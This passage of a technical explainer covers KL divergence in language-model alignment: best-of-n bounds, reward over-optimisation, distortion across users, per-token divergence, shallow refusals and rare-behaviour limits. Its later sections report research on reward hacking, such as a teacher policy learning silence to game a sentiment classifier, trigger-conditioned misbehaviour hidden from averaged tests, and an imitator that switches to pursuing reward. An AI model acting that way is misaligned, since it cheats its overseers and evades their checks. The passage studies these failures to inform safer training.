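| Samples | Divergence (nats) | Divergence (bits) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain of the optimal policy |
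|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The gains are in standard deviations and assume normally distributed rewards. Best-of-16 achieves 92% of the gain the optimal policy would achieve at the same divergence. Increasing the divergence of best-of-n sampling takes much more computation, since each additional nat requires almost three times as many samples.

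*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula for the divergence, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula gives 2.65 bits for 16 samples and grows without limit as samples are added. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice and no two responses have equal rewards. Long conversational answers scored by a reward model usually meet both conditions. On checkable tasks, where every reward is 0 or 1, many responses tie, and the divergence can't exceed $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a policy with pass rate $p$.

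Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ responses beats a single response from the reference model with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, when both are scored with the same reward. For 16 samples this limit is 94%, so fewer than 3 bits per response are enough to win almost every comparison.

Best-of-n matches the optimal policy exactly for only one shape of reward distribution. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, and the optimal policy multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so the two can agree if the reward is a constant plus a multiple of $\log u$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is also necessary when no two responses have equal rewards. Such rewards have a maximum, and their probability declines exponentially with distance below it.

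They also study long responses whose reward is a sum of local rewards, each depending on a short stretch of text. The divergence per token between the two methods shrinks to zero as responses get longer, but the number of samples has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens would need about 22,000 samples. At 0.1 nats per token, the number of samples would have 44 digits.

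*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a small change to the method that helps with fewer samples. The modified method picks a sample at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top one. Its divergence from the optimal policy falls in proportion to $1/n$.

### Over-optimisation

These calculations take the reward as given, but people don't always prefer the response that a reward model scores higher.

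Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the difference with models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

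Bai and colleagues had already noticed in Anthropic's early runs that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The proxy score in the new experiments eventually did the same. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, which differ between the two methods, its curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

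The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The second falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at 7.4 times its own peak's KL divergence. Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats.

Random errors in the proxy would explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. The gold score would then rise half as fast as the proxy score, but it would never fall. A decline requires errors that become more common or more harmful among the responses with the highest proxy scores.

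Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Since the theoretical optimum of KL-penalised training is at least as good as best-of-n, the trained policies must have scored well below the best reward possible for their divergence. Some changes to a policy, such as a different choice of synonyms, increase the divergence without affecting the reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how strongly different methods optimise.

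They also found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but win rates still declined.

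In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, by contrast, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to make learning faster, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. Regularisation came back as models began to use tools extensively, but it now limits drift from the policy that generated the training samples, which need not be the original reference model.

### How much divergence the data can support

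More comparisons make a better reward model, so they should allow a larger KL budget. Gao and his colleagues saw that more data raised the gold score, but they found no clean law for how. Aouad and colleagues propose one: the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget.

In this argument, training is a search for the best item in a large collection. Each response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable for any prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The gain therefore can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, however large the KL budget is, and a budget much above $\log(pM)$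 only increases the risk of over-optimisation.

Suppose that one response in a thousand suits a given prompt. The 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF would support a divergence budget of about 5.8 nats and a reward gain of at most 3.4 standard deviations. Doubling the dataset would add 0.7 nats to the budget and 6% to the gain.

Independence is a strong assumption because it implies that learning how people rate one polite answer gives no information about how they rate another, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise. The law's support therefore comes mainly from experiments. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score.

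For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to be reliable. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. These results are strong evidence that each doubling of the data adds little, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing samples without training a policy, and used no human labels.

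### When the budget goes to the wrong response

The gold reward model represented a single judge, but real users disagree. Gölz and his colleagues ask how well a policy serves them on average. They define the *distortion* of a training method as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy within the KL budget could reach to the average utility that the method reaches. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, another policy within the budget would give users twice the average utility. Rate-distortion theory uses the same word for a different quantity, the error in a copy.

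In their model, each user has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$, where $s$ is the sharpness of the choices. They prove that under a KL constraint the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $s$. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

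The proof uses an example that needs only three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The table works it out for $s = 10$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the majority | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to a minority of 1 in 2,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| Chance of winning against $c$ | 0.035% | 0.050% | |
| Probability under the reference model | almost 50% | almost 50% | almost 0 |

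Response $c$ is the best, but the reference model hardly ever writes it. If its probability is small enough, a divergence of 1 bit can't make it common. That is enough, though, to move all of the probability to either $a$ or $b$. Of those two, $a$ is better, and 73% of users would prefer it in a direct comparison.

If $c$ appears in nearly all of the comparisons, the reward model instead gives $b$ a higher reward than $a$. Both almost always lose to $c$, but the few users who love $b$ choose it over $c$ almost every time. This outweighs the majority's very slight tendency to pick $a$ over $c$ by chance. RLHF therefore uses the whole bit of divergence to make $b$ more likely, and the average utility is about 220 times lower than if it had used the same bit on $a$. Without the KL constraint, RLHF would have chosen $c$ and done well.

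How much this matters depends on conditions that real training may not meet. The example requires very consistent users. At $s = 10$, someone choosing between a perfect and a worthless response picks the worthless one once in 22,000 choices. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated even their strong preferences only 73.9% of the time, which would correspond to a gap of about 1.7 in $s$ times utility.

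The example also needs comparisons involving responses that the reference model almost never gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch between the compared responses and the reference model's own causes the exponential loss. If the compared responses come from the reference model and the size of the rewards is limited, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to $s$. In the example, most informative comparisons would then be between $a$ and $b$, and the reward model would learn that people prefer $a$. With a mismatch, the loss also depends on $B$, the largest log ratio between the two response distributions, and in a typical case it grows roughly as $sB$. Developers who reuse a public preference dataset with responses from other models are more exposed to this loss than those who collect comparisons on their own model's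 outputs.

Some loss remains even with unlimited data. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is 5 for $s = 10$ and 1.2 for $s = 1.7$. Pooled comparisons show how many people prefer a response but not how strongly each of them does. Gölz and colleagues prove that *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this limit under any KL budget. Instead of fitting a single reward, it looks for a policy that no other policy within the budget would beat in a vote. In the example it would choose $a$.

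The limit applies to policies that treat all users alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, under the same KL budget for everyone. A group's distortion approaches 1 when its members mostly share a favourite response and the budget allows that response. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

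## Where in the outputs does the change appear?

A language model writes one token at a time, so the KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. The terms of this sum show where in the response the fine-tuned model differs from the reference model.

### Splitting the divergence between tokens

Because the probabilities of tokens multiply, the log ratio between two policies for a whole response is a sum of log ratios, one per token. Averaging over the new policy's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

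$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Each term compares what the two models would write next after the same beginning, and it is the new policy that writes the beginnings.

Here is an example with invented probabilities. A user makes a harmful request, and each model opens with either "Sure" or "Sorry". The rest of the response counts as a second step, in which the model either refuses or doesn't.

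| Invented probabilities | Reference model | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Sorry" | 20% | 80% |
| Refuses after "Sorry" | 90% | 90% |
| Refuses after "Sure" | 10% | 50% |

The first word contributes $0.8\log_2 4 + 0.2\log_2\tfrac14 = 1.2$ bits. After "Sorry" the two models behave identically, so that case adds nothing. After "Sure" they diverge by 0.74 bits, but the new policy opens that way only 20% of the time, so the second step adds 0.15 bits. The total is 1.35 bits, and 89% of it comes from the first word.

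The first word also produces most of the change in behaviour. The reference model refuses 26% of the time and the new policy 82%. Changing only the first word would raise the rate to 74%, because the later words depend on it. This change enters the sum only once, at the first word. A full refusal that opens with "Sorry" has become four times as probable, but its later words add no divergence because both models continue "Sorry" in the same way.

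Reversing the direction of the divergence changes the comparison at each step. It also changes how much each beginning counts, because the reference model now generates the beginnings. That model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time, so the second step contributes 0.42 bits instead of 0.15, and the total rises to 1.62 bits. The first word still contributes 1.2 bits, but only because the invented probabilities for it are symmetric.

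Responses sampled from the new policy provide estimates of these terms, just as they do for the total. At every position, one can compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary, or just take the log ratio for the token that the policy sampled. The second method is cheaper and correct on average, but noisier. In the example, it gives +2 bits for "Sorry" and −2 bits for "Sure". Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, use a third estimator that is never negative. If $r$ is the sampled token's old probability divided by its new one, the estimate in nats is

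$$r - 1 - \log r.$$

The average of $r$ over the new policy's tokens is 1, so the added term, $r-1$, averages zero. In the example, the estimates are 0.92 bits for "Sorry" and 2.33 bits for "Sure", which again average 1.2 bits.

### How many tokens alignment shifts

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their aligned versions. The chat version of Llama-2-7B, whose training included SFT and human feedback, answered 1,000 instructions by always choosing its most probable next token. Given the same preceding text, the pretrained model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

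The remaining tokens, called shifted tokens, were often words that set the tone or signal caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Facts mostly appeared at positions where the models agreed. In one example, the pretrained model also ranked the key answer, "Chihuahua", first. The KL divergence between the models fell as the response went on.

These figures describe alignment as a whole. In two other pairs, the aligned model had gone through SFT but not preference training, and the share of shifted tokens was similarly small.

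Responses can differ substantially even when the models agree at most positions. If each position matched independently with a probability of 77.7%, a 20-token response would match in full only 0.6% of the time. The agreement also depends on giving the pretrained model the aligned model's preceding tokens as context. Changes in probability may not affect rank, since a token that rises from 51% to 99% stays in first place.

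*Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) isolates the effect of preference training by comparing LLaMA-2 before and after DPO. Shifted tokens were more common on prompts from the same domain as the training data than on others, so the count depends on the test prompts. In *PMoL* (2024), the divergence between pretrained and chat models fell on average over the course of a response, but individual examples showed no clear link between a token's position and whether it had shifted.

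### The opening words of a refusal

The change is most concentrated at the start of an answer when the model refuses a request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the pretrained version, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a set opening, 14.4% when they made it begin with "I apologize", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could prevent many harmful answers by changing only the first few words.

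Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence at each position and found it much higher in the first few tokens than later. They conclude that most of the divergence from safety training occurs in those first tokens. However, they measured it on harmful answers written by another model, whereas the chain rule uses the aligned model's own responses. An aligned model almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so any divergence there would add very little to the chain rule's total.

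Reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the policy writes, so it has little influence on how the policy would continue from openings it doesn't produce. For example, a policy that always opens with a refusal gets no penalty for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

Evidence on DPO alone is less extreme. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 rejected responses. After standard DPO, the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 on the study's scale, so the effect extended beyond the opening words. A version of DPO that presents the data in stages raised this average to 9.0. The staged version multiplied suppression by about 3 over the whole response and by 2.7 at these later positions, so it strengthened the effect throughout the response without shifting it toward later tokens.

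### Sparse changes from checkable rewards

Meng and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer. They compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions. SimpleRL was trained with GRPO, and the other with DAPO, a variant that has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability. On AIME competition problems, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pretrained and trained models' next-token distributions at each token. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit.

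The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. The method favours this result because the researchers compared only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. If both models gave the same token more than 70%, the divergence counted as exactly zero. But the changes were still sparse when the researchers repeated the measurement with full distributions.

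On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, though individual responses varied widely. Where the models differed, training had mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the pretrained model. The DAPO model's top-ranked token was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80% of the time, and only about 5% of these top-ranked tokens had a probability below 1% before training.

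SFT on 42,000 examples of another model's reasoning changed far more positions, spread throughout the response. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' ranking test, also reports that SFT shifted many more tokens than GRPO, including many formatting words. Like SFT, DPO trains on fixed responses, so it may also change more positions than GRPO.

### Do the most divergent tokens matter most?

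Meng and colleagues tested whether the few divergent positions matter. They had one model write a response but drew the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table shows results on AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Model that wrote the response | Source of swapped tokens | Changed tokens per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
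|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Pretrained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Pretrained | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Pretrained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, changing 13 tokens per response raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. Many of the swapped tokens were plausible alternatives that a reader might consider equivalent, but the reasoning that followed was different.

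The divergent positions together therefore account for the gains, but this doesn't show that the most divergent ones matter most. Where the two models agree, drawing a token from the other one changes nothing, so only divergent positions could have had an effect. If the threshold $\varepsilon$ applies to the KL divergence, the chain rule also limits how far the mixture can be from the model that supplies the swapped tokens:

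$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{mixture}\,\|\,\text{supplier}) \le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0],$$

where $N_0$ is the number of tokens left unswapped. This limit can be loose. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 950 unswapped tokens, it is about 28 nats. But most of those tokens have almost no divergence, so the true figure is probably much lower, and the mixture should behave much like the supplier.

When Meng and colleagues limited the number of swaps, they always made the earliest ones, and accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose. An early swap can affect more of the text than a late one, so these results combine the effects of divergence and position. Swapping equal numbers of highly and moderately divergent tokens at similar positions would separate these effects.

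A training experiment gives another reason for doubt. Giving extra weight to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed a lot raised average accuracy on three competitions from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving it instead to tokens whose probabilities had changed little raised accuracy to 44.9%, so the choice of tokens made almost no difference.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, ran a similar swap experiment on chat models, whose training combined instruction tuning with human feedback. Whenever the pretrained Llama-2-70B was uncertain, giving its most probable token less than 40% probability, the much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat supplied the next word. The swaps affected about 10% of the tokens and raised the average score on 11 tasks from 33.8% to 57.9%. The small chat model alone scored 42.5%, and the chat version of the large model scored 56.7%.

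One arithmetic problem shows how a few words can have such an effect. On its own, the pretrained model immediately gave a wrong answer. When a chat model supplied "Sure, I'd" and then "So, let's", the pretrained model solved the problem step by step. These words contain no information about the answer and would count as style in a tally of shifted tokens, but they determined whether the model reasoned before answering.

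### Which tokens training needs

Another way to find the important tokens is to train on only some of them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) selected tokens by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. When Qwen3-8B solved AIME problems, half of its tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while the top fifth had more than 0.67. The high-entropy tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning. Many low-entropy tokens just completed a word.

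The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as training on all tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy was higher than with all tokens, by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points on AIME 2025. Training on only the other four fifths worked much worse.

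Information theory partly explains where the change appears. Since mutual information can't exceed entropy, a token with 0.01 nats of entropy can carry at most 0.01 nats about whether the response succeeds. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses such a bound to argue that low-entropy tokens have little room for useful change. A high-entropy token may still be unimportant, though, because the model may only be splitting its probability between two synonyms. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) therefore combines entropy with the probability of the sampled token.

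Training on a selected fifth of the tokens can also work when the selection itself adds nothing. According to *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), Wei and colleagues found that a random 20% of tokens preserves much of the full update in reinforcement learning. Good results from a selected fifth are therefore convincing only if they are better than those from a random fifth.

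Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, compared preference training on selected tokens with training on all tokens. They used SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model, and trained only on tokens whose probability was below the average for the response, which were between 40% and 49% of tokens. The resulting Mistral-7B model won 28.9% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for length, compared with 4.8% before preference training. Training on all tokens gave 27.1%, and training on a random selection of the same size gave 23.3%.

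The random selection thus kept 83% of the improvement from using all tokens, and 85% on Llama-3-8B. The preference signal seems to be spread over many tokens, with somewhat more in those to which the model assigns low probability. When the researchers trained only on the high-probability tokens, the model learned to distinguish preferred from rejected responses in the training data, but its own responses either hardly improved or got worse. *Se-DPO* (2026) keeps all the tokens but varies the strength of the KL penalty from token to token, whereas standard DPO uses the same $\beta$ for all of them.

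Much of the information that predicts the labels comes early in the responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), reward models and DPO policies trained on only the first half or less of each response often did as well as those trained on complete responses. On one dataset, a reward model trained on the first 40% of each response did better than one trained on complete responses. Cutting text can't add information about the labels, so the later text must have made the useful patterns harder to learn.

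### A narrower range of responses

Alignment also makes a model's responses less varied. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the variety with a *branching factor*,

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y \mid x)}{N}\right),$$

where $H(Y \mid x)$ is the entropy of the response in nats and $N$ its length in tokens. A model with a branching factor of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as one that chooses among four equally likely tokens at every step, which is 2 bits per token. Aligned models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their pretrained versions. At the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits per token to 0.3.

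Preference training causes only part of this loss of variety. In one series of models that wrote stories, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. That is a loss of 0.79 bits per token from SFT and 0.11 from preference training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 also lost more variety in SFT (42.3%) than in DPO (20.5%), but the 13-billion-parameter version lost less in SFT (14.9%) than in DPO (25.6%). A form of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the updated model's own outputs avoided some of the loss.

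The branching factor also tends to fall over the course of a response, but it does so in pretrained models too, even when the prompt is random characters. Inserting unexpected text raises the branching factor again. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the model's conditioning on its own earlier words, and the lower overall level to alignment. When they had a small aligned model supply occasional words to pretrained Llama-3-70B, the larger model's branching factor also fell. They take this to support the view that alignment steers a model towards predictable continuations it had already learned.

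They also cut off responses at the 25th or 200th token and had the model write a new continuation. Accuracy fell, and it fell more after the later cut, which they interpret as evidence that the model had committed to a line of reasoning. However, a new continuation from the same model under the same sampling settings should be right as often, on average, as the original, so the fall must have another cause, perhaps the way they selected the original responses.

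A model can diverge from its reference model without losing variety. In the invented example, the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" has an entropy of 0.72 bits both before and after training, although the two distributions diverge by 1.2 bits.

### How much of the change is style?

Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* compares two answers from Tülu 3 70B, one from before DPO and one from after, to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The first is four paragraphs of prose. The second contains similar information but adds numbered lists and bold headings, and it is longer even though this version of DPO included a control for length. Lambert attributes the tendency towards longer answers to the preferences of average users, who can find a long answer more thorough and trustworthy.

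Training can change the length of responses without obviously shifting any token. Suppose the reference model has a 20% probability of ending its response after each sentence, and training halves that to 10%. The average response doubles from five sentences to ten, but the two models diverge by only 0.05 bits at each decision to stop or continue. Continuing is more probable than stopping both before and after training, so a test based on ranks would find no difference.

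To test how much of an improvement comes from response length, AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. It fits a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then predicts how often a language model would win if the lengths were equal. The table uses results from Yoon and colleagues to compare the gain from preference training on both measures, in percentage points.

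| Model before preference training | Method | Gain in raw win rate | Gain with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base with SFT | DPO | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3-8B Base with SFT | DPO | 20.1 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | DPO | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | DPO | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | CPO | 19.2 | 5.4 |

Response length explains little of the gain from DPO in these tests, but nearly three quarters of the gain from CPO, another method that trains directly on comparisons. It also explains most of one gain from Yoon and colleagues' method. On Llama-3-8B Base, training on selected tokens beat training on all tokens by 7.0 points in raw win rate, but by only 1.3 points after controlling for length.

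Controlling for length does not control for other elements of style, such as lists, headings and a friendly tone. It can also hide a real improvement, since a longer answer may be better because it says more. One could instead have a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain format before the judge compares them, or test the models on tasks where a program checks the answer and style does not affect the score.

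Another test is to ask for the style in the prompt. Lin and colleagues gave pretrained models a system prompt and three example answers written in the style of a chat assistant. On 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had gone through SFT, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which had also learned from human feedback. But the examples taught the pretrained models to answer questions as well as how to phrase the answers. One could isolate the contribution of preference training by giving the same style prompt to a model that has finished SFT and measuring how much of the later improvement from DPO it reproduces.

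## Can a small divergence carry a large change in behaviour or values?

A small divergence can have large effects because a few opening words can determine the rest of a response. The KL divergence still strictly limits how common a new behaviour can become, which is one reason developers restrict the divergence.

### What the divergence guarantees

Take any behaviour that one can recognise in a response, such as insulting the user. Let $q$ be its probability under the reference model and $p$ its probability under the new policy, and sort all responses by whether they show it. By the chain rule, the total divergence is the divergence between these two probabilities plus the average divergence within the two groups. The second part can't be negative, so

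$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

A policy reaches this minimum if it changes only how common the behaviour is. Raising a behaviour from 1% to 50% requires a divergence of at least 1.61 nats, or 2.33 bits. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain requires at least 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits.

| Frequency before training | Nats to reach 1% | Nats to reach 10% | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 100% |
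|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

A small divergence therefore prevents a rare behaviour from becoming usual, but still allows it to become much more common. With a divergence of 0.08 nats, training can raise a behaviour's frequency from one in a million conversations to about one in a hundred.

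Policies with the same divergence can also pose very different risks. Best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of 1.84 nats and never multiplies a response's probability by more than 16, so a behaviour that the original model shows in one in a million responses stays below 16 in a million. Another policy with the same divergence could show that behaviour in about 17% of its responses.

### Prompts that the average hides

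The guarantee applies to the prompts used to measure the divergence, and developers usually average over many of them, so a small average can include a large change on a few prompts. If a policy diverges by 20 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and matches the reference model on all others, the average is 0.002 nats. A divergence of 20 nats is enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference model would give about twice in a billion attempts. A test on 1,000 random prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including an affected prompt.

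It is easy to make a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a specific word. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning can produce one.

A divergence measured on training prompts also does not limit how much behaviour can change on other prompts. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that hardly affects answers about cooking could change answers about medicine. The inequality limits the change in the medical answers only if the divergence is measured on medical questions.

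### A teacher who falls silent

How a KL budget is spread over a conversation also matters. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral, a pretrained language model. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the policy had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token transcript.

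With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats wasn't enough to guarantee silence, but the teacher used almost all of it to make silence more likely. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

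Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. After several empty exchanges, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. In the earlier politeness example, every response added another bit because each one answered a separate prompt.

The total budget matters more than the average per token. Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the transcripts to 512 tokens without changing the total budgets, which halved the average from 0.08 to 0.04 nats per token in the 20-nat case. Empty responses remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the lower average might suggest a teacher closer to the original model. A limit per token has its own weakness, because it lets the total grow with length. At 0.04 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens can use 40 nats.

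Staying close to the reference model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people whose writing it imitates. If people never do something and the reference model does it 1% of the time, a policy identical to the reference model has an infinite divergence from the people. A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, but Mixtral seems to give such behaviour more probability than people do.

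Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects divergence with description length. Their ideal imitator considers every program that could have produced its training data and gives each a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$. For every such program, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward. If the addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original, and no past data can distinguish the two. The imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$, so

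$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{switch}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{imitator}}) \le \Delta \text{ bits},$$

however long the policy goes on pursuing the reward. The extra length $\Delta$ mainly covers descriptions of the event, the reward and a search for good actions. More training data help very little, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

No computer can run this ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues write that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment supports one part of the argument, that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into a simple behaviour with only a small divergence. They propose a more cautious reference model, though nobody has yet built a practical version. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it, and asks for help when the plausible models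 disagree.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A small divergence can greatly increase the average reward while leaving almost every response unchanged. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is possible when the rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

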